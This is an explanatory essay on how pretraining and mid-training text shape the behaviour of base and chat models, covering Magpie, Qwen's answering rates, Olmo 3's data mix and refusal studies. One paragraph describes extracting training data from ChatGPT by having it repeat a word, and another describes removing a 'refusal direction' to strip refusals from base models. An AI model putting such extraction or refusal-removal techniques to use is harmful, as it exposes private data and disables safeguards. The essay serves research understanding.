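Tuned models still show signs of the text they first learned to predict. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model basing the Assistant on characters from pretraining, most of whom are human. A simpler explanation is that web pages about human biology are nearly always written that way, and both could be true.

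Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, got a chat model to write the user's side of the conversation. They gave Llama 3 Instruct only the start of the template, up to the point where the user's words would go. The model wrote a plausible user question and ended the turn. By repeating this and having the model answer its own questions, they produced 4 million requests with responses. Over half of the requests in one of the resulting collections were for information, and others were for advice, planning or creative writing.

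The method works even on models whose tuning left the requests out of the loss. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models still memorise what requests are like. Pretraining could also explain some of this, since a question is likely to follow a user label, and a loss that ignores the user's turn does not directly train the model to change that prediction. The tendency to write more questions may therefore survive tuning. Users don't normally see it because the reply ends at the end-of-turn token, before the next user turn.

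Without the template, even recent assistants can behave like base models. Given the plain text "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a programming notebook file, closing the quotation and adding details such as the Python version. This can also happen inside the template. Claude Opus 4.5 continued with a Python program when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in code.

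Post-training has some effect outside the Assistant's turn. In one test, the user's message described a coin toss that would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a probability puzzle or a request to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with the side of the coin that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances, as a good predictor of coin tosses should.

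An odd request can also make the model go back to predicting documents. Researchers recovered a website's terms of service from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word over and over. After many repetitions, the output sometimes changed into text resembling the pretraining corpus. Post-training had made this text very unlikely in an ordinary reply, but the model could still produce it.

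## Why do some base models answer questions anyway?

Some recent base models answer a bare question much as an assistant would, without post-training or a prompt such as URIAL. Two changes in their training text could explain this. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many chatbot replies online and written a lot about chatbots, so crawlers now collect many pages where an assistant answers a question. Developers have also started deliberately adding instruction data to pretraining, usually in a late stage called *mid-training*. Both changes increase the share of documents in the mixture formula where an answer follows the question.

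### Qwen's perfect answering rate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They presented each question on its own, in Qwen's chat template, and in a DeepSeek template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each response just continued the text or tried to answer the question, however badly.

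The base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family answered 100% of the questions without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with DeepSeek's template than without one. The "A:" label had the same effect in the worked example. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate, and Liu, Chen and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model". Its low rate is probably not due to a lack of ability, since it was by far the largest model in the test, with 685 billion parameters.

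A competition problem is an easier case than the rusty pan, because a solution often follows such a problem on the web. But all the models got the same questions, so this doesn't explain the differences between them.

Two of the Qwen models had extra training in mathematics. The table shows their average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics tests with greedy decoding.

| Text added to the question | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
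|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| None | 33.1 | 38.2 |

URIAL's examples made Llama 2 much more helpful, but here both models did best with no added text at all. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that its developers joined each question directly to its answer and trained on the result as ordinary text. For a question q and an answer o, the loss would then be

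−ln p(q, o) = −ln p(q) − ln p(o | q)

The last term is the loss that instruction tuning minimises. Pretraining on joined pairs would therefore include instruction tuning, and would also train the model to write the questions. These documents would begin with a bare question, so putting a template in front of it would make the text less like the training data.

This hypothesis fits the table well, but outsiders can't search Qwen's training text to confirm it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining.

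### What goes into mid-training

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes mid-training as a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, higher-quality selection of text. Developers gradually lower the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, but the model still learns by predicting the next token. The Allen Institute for AI's mid-training data for OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a set of language tasks written as instructions with answers.

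*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full training recipe for the next generation of models. The main pretraining stage used 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic PDFs and code. Mid-training then used about 100 billion tokens from 24 sources, which the table groups by type.

| Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Documents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Code | 20.0 | 27.9 |
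| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 | 127.9 |
| Synthetic reasoning | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 | 1.2 |

Questions with answers and instructions with responses make up 20% of the tokens but 61% of the documents, because most of them are very short. The largest source of questions is Reddit. GPT-4o mini rewrote posts and comments from academic subreddits as multiple-choice questions, averaging about 58 tokens each. The rewriting probably removes any bot signature or removal notice in the original thread. Training on these questions could teach the model to follow a question with a list of options, as GPT-3 did with the question about code.

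The developers also tested how to format the instruction data. When the data contained the special markers of a chat template, the model kept writing those markers in its output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49 to 0. They left the markers out, so an instruction example in *Olmo 3* is a request, a blank line and a response, with no label to show that an assistant is speaking. A question typed into the finished base model therefore looks like the beginning of such an example.

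Instructions with responses account for only about 0.1% of all the tokens in Olmo 3's training. An invented example shows how such a small share could still have a large effect. Suppose that one training document in 1,000 is an instruction example and that half of these examples open with a bare question. Suppose also that only one in 2,000 of the other documents opens that way. The two groups then contribute almost equal numbers of documents that open with a question:

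0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 and 0.999 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0005

Half of all such documents would be instruction examples, where an answer always comes next. For the rust question, the chance of a direct answer would rise from 32% to about 66%, and the chance of the closing notice would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%.

The real effect is probably larger, because this calculation gives all training text equal weight, but mid-training comes near the end. The loss then depends only on the mid-training text, so the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in that text. *Olmo 3* also cites research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

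Developers have good reason to include this data. The Olmo 3 team trained two models on the same number of tokens, one with instruction and reasoning data in the mix and one without. Even before post-training, the model with the added data did better on every group of base-model tests, which measure abilities such as mathematics and coding. Researchers could directly measure how much the added data contributes to answering by giving both models a set of bare questions.

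### Refusals before and after ChatGPT

Chatbot text can also enter a corpus by accident, which is how xAI explained Grok's copied refusal. Refusals are useful for studying this because chat models tend to phrase them in recognisable ways.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. All the prompts had labels for the user and the assistant, so these rates apply to an assistant's turn in a dialogue, not to a bare question.

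LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three, because its web data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without any text from ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The Qwen and Gemma base models often refused in the style of a chat model.

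In a discussion below the post, the researchers added a result for Pythia 12B, whose training corpus, The Pile, dates from 2020. It refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt began with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals only said it didn't understand or couldn't help. One commenter suggested that older text would produce refusals because a base model probably predicts that an assistant will have more scruples than a henchman.

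*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) supports the idea that ordinary pretraining provides much of this ability. Models trained only on responses, including refusals with reasons, refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with responses. This extends Hewitt and colleagues' result to refusals.

Kissane and colleagues also compared the networks' average internal state for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones, and called the difference the *refusal direction*. Adding it to the base models' internal states made them refuse over 88% of harmful requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but not in LLaMA 1. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the Qwen and Gemma base models already had, but it may have changed more in LLaMA 1.

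ChatGPT output on the web could explain this difference, but LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request. Developers' deliberate choices could also explain it. Commenters pointed out that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, included instruction data, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its corpus. Because the three models differ in so many ways, the experiment can't separate the effects of chatbot text on the web from those of data that developers added or removed.

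### Imagined conversations from DeepSeek V3.1

An informal experiment posted on an internet forum gives examples of the assistants that a recent base model predicts. It used the base version of DeepSeek V3.1, which DeepSeek made by extending the original V3 base model to handle longer texts. The original V3 base model had the lowest answering rate in the mathematics experiment. The prompt was a single sentence introducing a conversation between a human and one of Grok-5, Claude-5 or GPT-5. The model continued the prompt 50 times for each name, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 2,000 tokens.

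Many of the 150 continuations were incoherent, and some turned into stories or research papers about AI. In the coherent conversations, the model usually first filled in details, such as extending "Claude-5" to "Claude-5.1-Sonnet", and then introduced the transcript. One introduction included dates in April 2024 and the human's username on a discussion forum. The assistants in these conversations explained how a pendulum works, praised vague scientific theories and comforted a user after a minor argument with a friend. One said that, as an AI language model, it had no feelings, and another claimed to be conscious.

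The base model wrote introductions as well as conversations, which is good evidence that it was still predicting documents. Web pages with chatbot transcripts often have a few introductory lines explaining who talked to which model and when.

The experiment doesn't measure how often a bare question gets an assistant's reply, because the prompt had already set up a conversation. In some conversations both speakers sounded like chatbots, and the experimenter took this as a sign that the web contains many exchanges between language models. The web may contain many, but a model that loses track of who is speaking could produce the same result. The experimenter also didn't try the prompt on a base model from before 2022, which could have written conversations with machines too, based on science fiction and older chatbots.

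### Base models with less assistant text

A better way to separate the two causes is to test base models whose training text lacks one or both of them. *Trinity Large* presents a 400-billion-parameter model that the American company Arcee AI released as several checkpoints, or saved versions. TrueBase is the checkpoint after 10 trillion tokens, "without any instruct data or LR anneals" (an *anneal* is a period of training with a falling learning rate). Arcee AI recommends it for research in *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*. *Trinity-Large-Base* describes a later checkpoint from the same training run, after 17 trillion tokens and mid-training. According to VentureBeat, developers typically introduce instruction data in the stages that TrueBase did not go through.

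Researchers could give both checkpoints the same bare questions. If TrueBase answered nearly all of them, instruction data could not be the reason, because TrueBase has had none. Chatbot text on the web would be a more likely reason, since TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens probably include many web pages with chatbot replies. If only the later checkpoint answered nearly all of them, the cause would be somewhere in the later training, but that includes 7 trillion more tokens and a falling learning rate as well as any instruction data.

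In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) avoid chatbot text by training talkie, a base model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists the twin as a download for controlled comparisons.

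If the twin answered bare questions more often than talkie, the difference would have to come from the training text. Chatbot text could be the cause, but so could forum threads, help pages or login banners, which are also missing from text written before 1931. The old text is also full of scanning errors. In separate tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

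Some later text also got past talkie's date filter, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This text is unlikely to include many chatbot transcripts, but it shows how hard it is to keep unwanted text out of a large corpus.

The chat version of talkie would be unsuitable for this comparison because modern chat models were used to train it. Levine and colleagues built its first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to avoid modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the judging stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles.

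The most useful comparison would be between two base models trained on similar web pages, one with only pages from before November 2022 and the other with later pages as well. LLaMA 1 and Pythia could stand in for the first model, but they differ from recent models in size, data quality and much else.

### What "base" means now

Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* disagreed about whether Qwen's models were really base models. One argued that instruction data near the end of training doesn't change how a model learns, which is by predicting text. Another agreed but objected that synthetic data and private instruction examples aren't text from the internet. Both points are correct. These models still predict documents, but many of the documents they train on now contain an assistant, or at least a question with a good answer directly below it. When such a model answers the rust question, it is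 continuing the document, just as GPT-3 was when it wrote more questions for a six-year-old, but its training has made an answer the more likely continuation.

A developer who calls a model "base" usually means only that it has had no separate post-training stage. Readers can infer little from the name about what was in the training text. Arcee uses both "Base" and "TrueBase" for checkpoints of one model, which shows how unclear the term has become.

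This matters for experiments that treat a base model as an untouched starting point. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as evidence that strong reasoning can come "purely from pre-training followed by reinforcement learning". How surprising this is depends on what was in the pretraining text. V3-Base's low answering rate suggests that it had seen fairly little instruction data. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found that it already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so this kind of self-correction did not begin with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) traces another of R1-Zero's habits, mixing languages in its answers, to V3-Base's multilingual training text.

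The choice of template can also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% with DeepSeek's template and 38.2% with no template. Training with that template could therefore produce a large improvement mostly by restoring an ability the model already had. *SimpleRL-Zoo* warns that the Qwen2.5 models may not represent base models in general, and also tests models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

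Studies of how little post-training a model needs have a similar weakness. If the base model was already trained on instruction examples, a thousand more may be enough only because of the earlier ones. The main results discussed above mostly avoid this problem because LIMA used the original LLaMA, and Hewitt and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, whose knowledge ends in September 2022 according to Kissane and colleagues. The same experiments on a 2026 base model would be harder to interpret.

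The proposed measurement of moderation notices would also need a suitable checkpoint. The finished Olmo 3 base model would probably generate fewer notices than a checkpoint saved just before mid-training, even though both were trained on the same forum pages.
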